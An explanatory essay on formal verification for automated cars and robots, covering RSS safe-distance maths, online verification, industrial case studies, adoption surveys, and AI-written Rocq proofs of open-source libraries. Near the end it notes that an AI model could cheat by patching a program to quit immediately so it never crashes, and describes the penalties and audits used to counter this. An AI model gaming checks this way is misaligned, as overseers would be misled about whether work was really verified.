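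The engineers have to prove that braking works from every situation the monitor permits, but nothing about the planner. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022), a doctoral thesis written at Zenseact, models the planner as a component that may request any acceleration within fixed limits, so the proof holds whether the planner is a neural network or handwritten code. It shows that a separate safety controller never lets the car exceed a given speed at or beyond a given point on the road. Selvaraj assumed without proof that keeping to this limit avoids a collision.

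Monitors are older than driverless cars and are routine in engine control, whether or not anyone has proved them correct. German carmakers, for example, have long shared a design for electronic throttles in which a second layer of software compares the engine's torque with the torque that the pedal position permits.

A false alarm does more harm here than in static analysis, where it only wastes an engineer's time. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. The monitor's rule has to be strict enough to prevent crashes without interfering with normal driving.

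### Deriving a safe following distance

Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published the best-known set of such rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit the car in front.
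- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about the car in front shows how the method works. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and continues to do so until its system reacts. Then it brakes, perhaps less strongly than the front car. The calculation needs six quantities:

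- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car can guarantee.
- b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

During the response time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes evenly from speed v at a rate b stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2b) to stop. The same formula gives the front car's stopping distance. The gap must make up the difference:

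d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car at no more than 8 m/s².

| Part of the manoeuvre | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car responds | 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 15.4 m |
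| Rear car brakes from 31.5 m/s | 31.5² / (2 × 4) | 124.0 m |
| Front car brakes from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 8) | −56.3 m |
| Required gap | | about 83 m |

The calculation compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough here because the front car brakes harder. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest at the end.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS lets the rear car continue for the response time, then requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this rule prevents rear-end crashes over a journey of any length. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was just large enough, so the car gets through it without a collision, and the next period starts the same way.

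A computer can check this rule quickly. It compares the car with each neighbour separately and applies the strictest resulting limit, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

### What the guarantee assumes

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking.

| Assumption | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m |
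| Front car could stop on the spot | 139 m |
| Rear car manages only 2 m/s² on a slippery patch | 207 m |

The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake, so it has to assume a limit. Assuming a higher limit makes the proof apply more often, but requires gaps so large that other drivers will keep moving into them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and propose that regulators set reasonable values. If the front car brakes harder than the agreed limit, the proof does not apply and the cars may collide.

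Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in more detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed Weast, but the researchers still found real problems. Friction varies with tyres, water and ice, and a car that is turning has less grip left for braking. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the gap in the example from 83 to about 97 metres. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated safe gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each could brake.

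They also found a kind of crash that the formula doesn't prevent. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But during the half-second response the rear car speeds up while the front car slows down, and the gap shrinks by 0.9 metres, then by another 1.5 metres before the rear car's stronger braking evens out the speeds. The cars collide if they start less than 2.4 metres apart, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less strongly, and Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected equation for the other case.

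A computer-checked proof makes such assumptions harder to overlook. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents one for the lengthwise part of RSS. The researchers built the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They also derived monitors from the formal model that check whether a simulated car behaves as the model predicts.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing varying road conditions into many small domains, such as dry flat road or possible ice on a hill. Engineers prove what distance is safe in each domain, and the car switches between domains as conditions change. This keeps the gaps between vehicles short when the road is dry. The proof depends on the car recognising its domain correctly, which remains a matter of probability.

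The largest assumption is that perception is accurate. The formula needs the position and speed of every relevant vehicle, so a monitor sets no limit for a lorry that the sensors have missed. Mobileye addresses this with redundant sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensing. The calculation works if two separate sensing systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, because both would then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain can affect cameras and laser scanners together, so their failures may not be independent.

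With perfect sensors, RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, under a definition of responsibility that Mobileye wrote and a court may not accept. The car can still be in a crash, because when it is boxed in on a busy motorway it cannot stop surrounding cars from swerving into it.

### IEEE 2846 and use in production

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to the working group's web page, *WG*, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. It does not prescribe RSS or any other formula. It also does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and the group states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A separate document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values for the assumptions.

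Intel's Jack Weast chaired the group for more than two years before Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair (IEEE, 2022). Companies other than Mobileye evidently took the subject seriously, but helping to write a standard does not show that a company's cars follow a proven rule.

The evidence that RSS is used in practice comes from Mobileye itself. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) describes RSS as the basis of its automated cars' driving policy. A Japanese Mobileye brochure lists RSS among the core technologies of SuperVision, a system on sale since 2021 that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road.

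RSS is less prominent in what Mobileye tells investors. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 does not list RSS among the five pillars of its technology. The report explains safety mainly through redundancy, with primary, guardian and fallback systems arranged so that two must fail at once for the whole to fail. This may be because the remaining risk lies in perception, since a correct following distance is of little use if the car has not detected the vehicle in front. Mobileye shipped about 35.7 million chips and systems that year, but most were for simpler driver assistance, so the total is a poor guide to how many cars use RSS. Going by Mobileye's own statements, RSS is in niche use.

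### Checking each manoeuvre on the road

Online verification analyses each particular situation while the car is driving, whereas RSS applies the same formulas everywhere. It calculates reachable sets, meaning all the places each road user could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. Researchers have used the same worst-case approach for robot arms near people, but on a road they can exclude many physically possible movements by assuming that other road users obey the traffic rules.

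Before each step, the system looks for a plan consisting of a short piece of the intended route followed by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. It accepts the plan only if the car's path never overlaps with any other road user's reachable set.

Suppose an automated car travels at 10 m/s towards a side street 18 metres ahead, from which another car might pull out. It plans to drive on for half a second, which covers 5 metres, and then make an emergency stop at 5 m/s², which takes another 10. The plan passes the check because the car would stop within 15 metres, so it may drive on. Half a second later the side street is 13 metres away, and a new plan of the same kind would again need 15 metres. If the other car could still pull out, the new plan fails the check, and the automated car carries out the emergency stop it has already verified, stopping 3 metres before the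 side street.

In 2014, Matthias Althoff and John Dolan demonstrated online verification in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested a later version in 2020 on critical city situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

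That is strong evidence for monitoring, because the planner could hardly have been worse. But the test replayed recorded traffic, so the other drivers could not react to the automated car. The guarantee also holds only if the sensors detect all other road users and those road users follow the rules. No carmaker appears to have announced the method in a product, so it counts as "pilot only".

### Lane changes at Zenuity

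Some of the software between perception and the brakes is conventional code, which established verification techniques can handle. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, tried three of these techniques on one module at Zenuity, the forerunner of Zenseact. The module tracks the stages of a lane change. It receives a request to move left, move right or stay, and passes commands to the software that plans the path.

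The requirement was that the car always changes lane to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had found that the software could break a similar rule. In some circumstances the car could signal right, check the traffic on the right and then move left.

| Tool | What the researchers prepared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica, for state machines | A hand-built model with 1,522,117 reachable states | Violation found in under a second, with a counterexample of 43 events |
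| TLC, a model checker | A hand-written translation of 250 lines | Violation found, with a counterexample of 5 steps |
| SPARK | The module rewritten in SPARK, with contracts | Some contracts unproved, cause unclear |

The two counterexamples differ in length partly because one step in the TLC model can cover a whole function, while the Supremica model has separate events for parts of it.

Selvaraj and colleagues first wrote one SPARK contract for the whole module, then added contracts to individual procedures when that was not enough. The tool warned that the lane-change contract might fail, but did not show whether the code was wrong or the proof needed more annotations. Scania's researchers had the same trouble with their verifier. Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that engineers should break the requirement down into contracts before writing the code, not afterwards as they had done.

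The researchers found it harder to choose the right level of detail and state the requirement precisely than to learn the tools. They considered the counterexamples the most useful result for the effort involved. The two model-based tools were not connected to the company's other software, so engineers would have had to update a second description of the module by hand. The study was a pilot, although Zenseact reportedly adopted SPARK for other components.

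Selvaraj's thesis reports that reviews and simulation confirmed the lane-change fault as a real bug. To avoid building models by hand, Selvaraj and colleagues tried two algorithms that learn a model by running the code. One never finished a model of the module. The other did, but only after the researchers merged some variables, which made the lane-change requirement difficult to express. They did not verify the learned model.

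The thesis also explains how a faulty controller can pass a proof. Suppose a model sets the obstacles' positions after the car has acted, and discards every run in which an obstacle comes too close. A controller that never brakes then counts as safe, because only runs without a close obstacle remain. A second error is to make assumptions that exclude every situation in which the car would need to act. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no runs remain and every statement about the model is trivially true. Selvaraj and colleagues proved conditions that rule out both errors. As a cruder check, engineers can substitute an obviously dangerous controller and confirm that the proof fails.

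### What can be proved about a neural network

The property that researchers most often try to prove about an image-recognition network is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image close to x:

for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, f(x′) = f(x)

If ε is two brightness levels out of 255, each value has five possibilities (down two, down one, unchanged, up one or up two). A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the statement covers about 10^2147 images, far too many to test one by one.

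Verifiers use the range calculation from static analysis. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron calculates x + y and another calculates x − y. Each neuron replaces negative results with 0, and the network outputs the first value minus the second. The first value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the output is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

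If the property requires an output above 0.7, this bound is too weak, so the verifier splits the problem at the point where the second neuron switches off. If x is at least y, the output is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is at least 0.8. If x is less than y, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x + y, which is also at least 0.8. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. Each neuron that might switch on or off can double the number of cases, but good tools avoid most of these splits by calculating tighter bounds.

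The tool α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, every year from 2021 to 2025. Recent rounds have included image classifiers with millions of parameters. These are far larger than the cruise controller with 30 hidden neurons that Nenchev's group verified, but much smaller than the networks in a driverless car.

Faster verifiers would not solve the problem with pedestrians. A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of one image, but not that the answer is right. If the network overlooks a cyclist in a photograph, the proof shows that it also overlooks the cyclist in every image in that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood also excludes changes that are common in driving. When a slight camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, pixel values along every sharp edge change by much more than two levels, so the proof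 does not cover the new image.

To prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of all images that contain one. A set of labelled photographs describes only those photographs. A second neural network could decide which images contain a pedestrian, but somebody would have to show that its decisions are right. Engineers could instead define a pedestrian as whatever a graphics program draws as a person, and prove that the network recognises those drawings. That proof would not cover a person in a costume that the program cannot draw.

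The required behavior of a network is easier to specify when it has only a few physical inputs. A learned cruise controller takes speeds and distances as inputs, so an engineer can state that it must brake whenever the gap is too small. Proof therefore suits learned control much better than learned perception.

### Scenario tests and simulation

Developers test perception, and the car as a whole, in scenarios such as a child running out from behind a parked van. They can repeat these tests after every software change. But a scenario with ten features and five settings for each has almost ten million variations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn of overfitting, in which developers tune the car until it passes the listed scenarios without making it safer in others.

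Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one planner's crash rate well and the next one's badly. If the new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

### How many miles are enough

Driving on real roads avoids these modelling problems, but fatal crashes are so rare that learning anything about them takes a very long time. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to do so, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a probability p of 0.0000000109 per mile.

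If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no more dangerous than that, this chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance depends on the death rate for human drivers and on how many deaths occur during the drive. Selvaraj's thesis gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would reduce the requirement to 224 million miles.

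| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths during the drive | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 0 | 275 million |
| The same | 1 | 435 million |
| The same | 2 | 578 million |
| The true rate is known to within 20% | About 96 | 8.8 billion |

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven distances of this order. In September 2026 it reported 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*), so it has probably passed 275 million since.

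That does not settle the matter, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of who caused them. If that death counts, the requirement rises to at least 435 million miles. Waymo's taxis also drive mainly in cities, while the national rate includes fast rural roads, so a fair comparison needs a human rate for the same streets.

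Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of miles should restart after every update. Waymo's miles cover many versions of its software. They support a claim about the company's record, but they are evidence for the current version's safety only if Waymo's engineers can show that the updates did not make the cars less safe.

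Less severe crashes are common enough to give clearer results. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Together, the 82% and 841 figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Both figures depend on how Waymo calculated the number of crashes human drivers would have had.

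An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Such data can show that the cars crash less often overall, but not that they are free of a rare and deadly fault. A proof could show that if somebody could write the specification.

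### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Developers of driverless cars combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which resembles the assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for AI systems. The main claim might be that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in one city. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones and support each with suitable evidence.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
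|---|---|
| The monitor keeps the required following distance | Proof |
| The brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² on the permitted roads | Track tests and maintenance records |
| The sensors detect vehicles within the required range | Recorded driving data and scenario tests |
| Serious hazards that nobody foresaw are rare | Driving statistics and incident reports |

The safety case shows that the proof in the first row holds only if the claims in the next two rows are true. It also lets an assessor see where the argument is weakest, which for a driverless car is usually perception.

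UL 4600, a US standard for automated vehicles, requires a safety case and leaves the development process to the company. Selvaraj notes that the standard highly recommends formal methods, a stronger rating than ISO 26262 gives them even at ASIL D. But formal methods are still one of several kinds of evidence.

In the EU, approval of a driverless system also involves an audit of the company behind it. Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing the company's safety management processes, policies and assignment of responsibilities. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system as meeting the requirements of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Mobileye does not mention RSS in its account of the audit.

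## Why engineers adopt or drop a technique

Surveys and interviews record the reasons engineers and researchers give for using or not using a technique. Most are about "formal methods", a broader term that covers writing formal specifications and models as well as verification.

### Who answered

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) collected 216 answers online between August 2017 and March 2019. They advertised the survey in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar channels, and estimate that 1 to 2% of the people they reached replied. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 leading specialists, and 130 answered. They also mention a 2013 survey by Davis and colleagues of 31 people from nine organisations in US aerospace.

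Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people for about an hour each and analysed 29 interviews, because one person turned out to lack relevant experience. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation*, focused on car engineers and surveyed 41 of them at Bosch.

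| Survey | Main questions | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Past use, planned use, motives and obstacles | Volunteers from interested online groups; 72% had used formal methods in an academic role and 50% as engineers or consultants |
| Garavel and colleagues | Success so far, obstacles, teaching and the future | Specialists with a professional stake in the field, chosen by the organisers |
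| Davis and colleagues | Barriers to adoption | A small sample from one heavily regulated industry |
| Kaleeswaran and colleagues | Difficulties with formal specifications, and opinions of formal methods | One company; everyone already had some knowledge of the subject |
| Brugger and colleagues | Successes, failures and barriers in deductive verification | 21 of the 30 worked in academia or the public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used |

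Most of these people already knew formal methods. Engineers who tried a verifier once and went back to testing are probably under-represented, although they would know most about why companies drop a technique.

The answers are also hard to divide between cars and robots. Garavel and colleagues didn't ask respondents where they worked. The projects that Brugger and colleagues heard about mostly concerned algorithms, cryptography, security and systems software, so the Bosch engineers are the clearest source on the car industry. The seven interviews with users of Dezyne are the closest evidence on machine builders, though the users' companies are not mainly robot makers.

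### More approval than use

At Bosch, 35 of the 41 engineers thought formal verification would at least probably make systems safer, and 34 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development.

Plans were equally positive. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, 26 of the 36 people who had never applied formal methods in any field planned to start, while only 9 of the 180 existing users planned to stop. The planned growth was in industrial roles, with little change among researchers and lecturers. But stating a plan in a questionnaire requires no commitment, and the survey didn't follow up to see who had carried theirs out.

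The experts were more cautious about formal methods' record to date. Only 3% called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 64% called it a partial success and 29% a partial failure. About a quarter thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry, and two thirds thought they were ready only to a limited extent.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents were motivated most by private interest and only weakly by regulators. A technique that depends on one person's interest can disappear when that person changes jobs. The researchers cite earlier work on software methods in general, which linked engineers' intention to use a method to whether their organisation requires it, whether it suits the way they already work, and what their colleagues and supervisors think of it.

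These surveys probably miss some successful use. One expert commented that a formal tool usually gets a new name once it succeeds. A systems engineer at Bosch pointed out that formal methods were already in use through the static analysers Astrée and Polyspace. Someone who runs such a tool every night may not think of it as a formal method.

### The obstacles they named

Garavel and colleagues let each expert choose up to 12 of 18 possible obstacles to wider use in industry. These are some of the results.

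| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 72% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 67% |
| Formal methods fit poorly into industrial design processes | 67% |
| The learning curve is steep | 64% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62% |
| Formal methods fit poorly into certification | 47% |
| They cost too much and bring no visible immediate benefit | 27% |
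| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13% |

The aerospace survey gave a similar picture, with education, tools and the industrial environment as the top three barriers.

Many of the experts are academics, who may notice a lack of training more readily than a lack of budget. Their list also had no entry for unclear requirements or for keeping proofs up to date. Both problems came up when Brugger and colleagues asked 29 people to describe their own projects. Eleven said that verification works only where the requirements are well defined, and 12 mentioned maintaining proofs. Among the more familiar points, 22 named how critical the software is as a key criterion for deciding when verification is useful, and 19 said the work takes a lot of expertise. These figures count the people who raised a point in conversation, so others may have agreed without mentioning it.

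Maintenance is difficult partly because a small change to the code can invalidate a proof. If a loop adds eight torque losses of up to 50 each and an engineer adds a ninth, the total can reach 450 instead of 400, and every contract that relied on the old limit must be rechecked. Eight interviewees also complained of unstable proofs. One described random proofs failing after a slight change to a definition. This can happen when an automatic solver no longer finds a proof that still exists. Problems caused by changes to unverified code can be harder to notice, because the changes may break an assumption behind the proof while the verifier still reports success.

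Brugger and colleagues found a conflict in the advice their interviewees commonly gave. The interviewees recommended starting verification early, while engineers can still shape the code to make it easier to prove. But they also preferred to verify code that hardly changes, and code changes the most early on. A component with a narrow and settled task avoids much of this conflict.

### An experiment with clearer counterexamples

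Only 14 of the 41 engineers at Bosch found formal notation easy to understand, and 18 found it hard. Thirty found it hard to identify contradictory specifications. Kaleeswaran and colleagues had developed software to help engineers identify them, and tested it on 13 engineers who knew formal methods.

The software explains the results of a model checker that compares a system's requirements with those of its components. Suppose an airbag must fire when any of four sensors detects a collision, and one component evaluates the sensors while another fires the airbag. If the requirement for the first component leaves out the rear sensor, the model checker returns a long violated formula and a list of states with the value of each variable. The software then names the components and requirements at fault, restates the requirements in fixed English patterns, and highlights the states and values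 that went wrong.

The engineers first worked on a simple airbag system using the model checker's ordinary output. Within fifteen days, they worked on a real Bosch power steering system using the explanation.

| Result | Ordinary output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| Found the result easy to understand | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Identified all the faulty components | 8 | 10 |
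| Identified all the contradictory requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Explained the cause correctly | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct repair | 4 | 9 |

The explanation probably helped, because the steering system was the harder of the two and the researchers had made the ordinary output easier by highlighting its contradictory requirements. But every engineer used the explanation second, after some practice, and no comparison group did both tasks without it. The researchers were also testing their own method, which may have made the engineers' opinions more favourable.

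Afterwards, 10 of the 12 engineers who answered thought the method was at least probably usable in real development, but only four of the nine who gave an opinion were positive about using it in their own projects. Most of the others said their current processes and tools did not suit it.

Comments in the larger survey describe a similar preference for convenience. One systems engineer wrote that Astrée and Polyspace find more defects than QA-C, another code analysis tool, but that many projects use QA-C because it is extremely easy to use. Another comment was that few engineers at Bosch want to formalise specifications, and that "even semi formal requirements patterns are seldom used". This supports the view that Bosch's work on requirement patterns never became routine there, despite good results.

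### Why Scania could not get further

Six case studies over eight years did not lead to wider use of formal verification at Scania. Nyberg and colleagues list 25 factors that helped or hindered it. Two of them applied to all four kinds of technique they tried: poor informal requirements hindered it, and automation helped.

Several of the other obstacles were organisational. Managers and engineers generally liked the idea but underestimated how much effort and skill it would take. Master's students did much of the work for their theses. A student can complete a proof in several months but has no authority to make a department maintain it.

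Legacy code raised the cost further. Verification tools work best on code and requirements that follow certain rules, which older software often breaks. The company may have to pay to rewrite both before the proof can begin, even though the software already works.

Product variants complicate the requirements as well as the code. If a braking requirement has different limits for a city bus and a mining truck, engineers have to keep the requirements for each component consistent with the limits for each vehicle. Teams must also agree on what each signal means. A proof that one system calculates a speed correctly is of little help if the receiving system reads kilometres per hour as metres per second.

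Scania would have needed to recruit formal verification specialists, and a cost-conscious department has to justify every new position. Nyberg and colleagues explain that senior managers approve such hires more readily when other companies are doing the same, but formal verification was not a trend in the car industry. ISO 26262 did not require it either, so the benefits had to justify the expense.

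The company faced what the researchers call a "Catch 22". Making the methods work takes a large investment, but companies want evidence that the methods work before investing. The safety standard can reinforce the problem. Nyberg and colleagues hope that successful pilots will lead to a revision of ISO 26262 that recommends formal verification more strongly or even demands it. Until that happens, managers have less reason to pay for the pilots.

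The researchers suggested escaping this in steps. Tool developers would first improve automation and work out with industry which coding rules make proofs practical. Better tools for writing requirements would follow, and then pilots on new products. Companies would rework their legacy software last. The researchers also thought automated driving might force a change if the amount of highly critical software grew beyond what testing could handle. By 2026, proof was still not a regular step in Scania's production work.

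### How the stated reasons compare with the outcomes

Lack of training explains only some of the outcomes. The people who checked Ford's two controllers already knew model checking, yet the requirements took most of their time, and the work remained a pilot. Bosch's developers can use Astrée every day without learning to write proofs. Training matters more for SPARK, since Zenseact's programmers needed a lot of practice to write contracts.

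Complaints about tools fit the evidence better, since Bosch's steering division switched to Astrée to get a better tool. But good tools were not enough at Ford, even though a commercial model checker settled most of the properties there.

Notation seems to matter less than the engineers expected. At Bosch, 34 of the 41 respondents thought they would definitely or very probably use formal methods if the notation were easier to understand. Requirement patterns already let engineers write ordinary English sentences, but according to their colleague, few people use them. Even with the patterns, engineers still have to decide exactly what the system should do. One Bosch respondent likewise commented that anyone who can specify a formal model can also manage the notation.

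Cost probably matters more than the experts' answers suggest. Only 27% chose it directly, but training, new tools and changes to how developers work also cost money. Of the experts, 15% expected formal methods to pay off immediately, 59% in the medium and long term, and 12% only in the long term. A manager with a budget for one vehicle project may not be able to wait that long. Bosch avoided this problem when it changed analysers because the division already used such tools and could compare their results on its own code.

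### Five conditions for survival

Five conditions help explain which techniques lasted in cars and robots. The exceptions in the table are techniques that lasted without meeting a condition or failed to spread despite meeting it.

| Condition | A case that fits | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Little specification work | Astrée comes with its properties built in, and parts of Bosch use it regularly | Zenseact reportedly writes a contract for every requirement of its SPARK components, and still uses SPARK |
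| Fit with existing tools | Bosch's steering developers can start Astrée with a single command | Simulink Design Verifier works inside Simulink, but did not get past trials at Scania and Ford |
| Credit under a standard | NVIDIA's process for SPARK lets proofs replace some of the tests that ISO 26262 recommends | The same standard gives abstract interpretation only its weaker recommendation, yet Bosch uses Astrée |
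| A small, stable component | Zenseact uses SPARK for its most critical components and C++ elsewhere | Bosch analyses programs of millions of lines while developers are still changing them |
| An owner who can require the result | CERN checks control programs for machines that it operates itself for decades | Scania develops much of its own software, but never made proof a required step |

No single condition is enough, and a technique can survive without some of them if others are strong. Little specification work, familiar tools and a small component all reduce the effort, while credit under a standard increases the benefit. Each Astrée check takes developers little effort, so the tool can survive without much credit. SPARK takes far more effort, but companies use it where a failure would be most serious and, at least under NVIDIA's process, can skip some testing.

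An owner matters because somebody has to keep funding the technique after the trial. Bosch's steering division could choose an analyser for its own developers, and Zenseact could decide to rewrite whole components. Carmakers that buy finished ECUs and firms that build robot cells for customers have less control. Scania had more control than either of these groups, but its case suggests that authority is of little use unless managers also see a benefit that justifies the cost.

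These conditions come from the same cases used to test them in the table, and there are too few cases to show which condition matters most. Some of the evidence, particularly about SPARK, comes from a vendor. A fairer test would use a case whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as the checks Robotizr has built into its platform for programming robot arms. These checks meet the conditions on specification work, existing tools and ownership. They earn little credit under robot safety standards, but their other advantages suggest they will still be in the product several releases from now.

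## Proofs written by AI and the cost of verification

Formal verification in cars and robots often stalled because it took skilled people so much time. Since 2025, AI models have been able to write many of the proofs, so some of the obstacles that stopped earlier trials may no longer apply.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

seL4, the operating-system kernel on which NIO based the one in its cars, is the usual example of how much work a proof used to take. It has about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Its developers needed about two person-years to build it and another 20 to verify it (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026), which means they verified roughly two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, verifying the truck brake controller that Astrée analysed in under an hour would take some 400 person-years. The two results aren't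 equivalent, because Astrée checked for run-time errors and data races, while seL4's developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification says.

Engineers build proofs of this depth in a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. They write the argument as a long series of small steps, and the software checks each one. Automatic solvers such as Z3 need less human guidance but handle only simpler kinds of statements.

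### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs call, for example to decompress a file. Anthropic's partner was Theorem, a start-up. VentureBeat reports that Theorem offers its tools to engineers who need guarantees before they accept a change to their code. Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI can do this work.

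The project avoided writing a specification for each library by using the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. It needs a fuzz harness, a small function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. "No input makes this harness crash" is a precise statement, and software can generate it for any harness. Lim and colleagues describe the process:

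1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process. It then generates the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
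3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them.

The model can cheat at the patching step by making the program quit immediately, so that it never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

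Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

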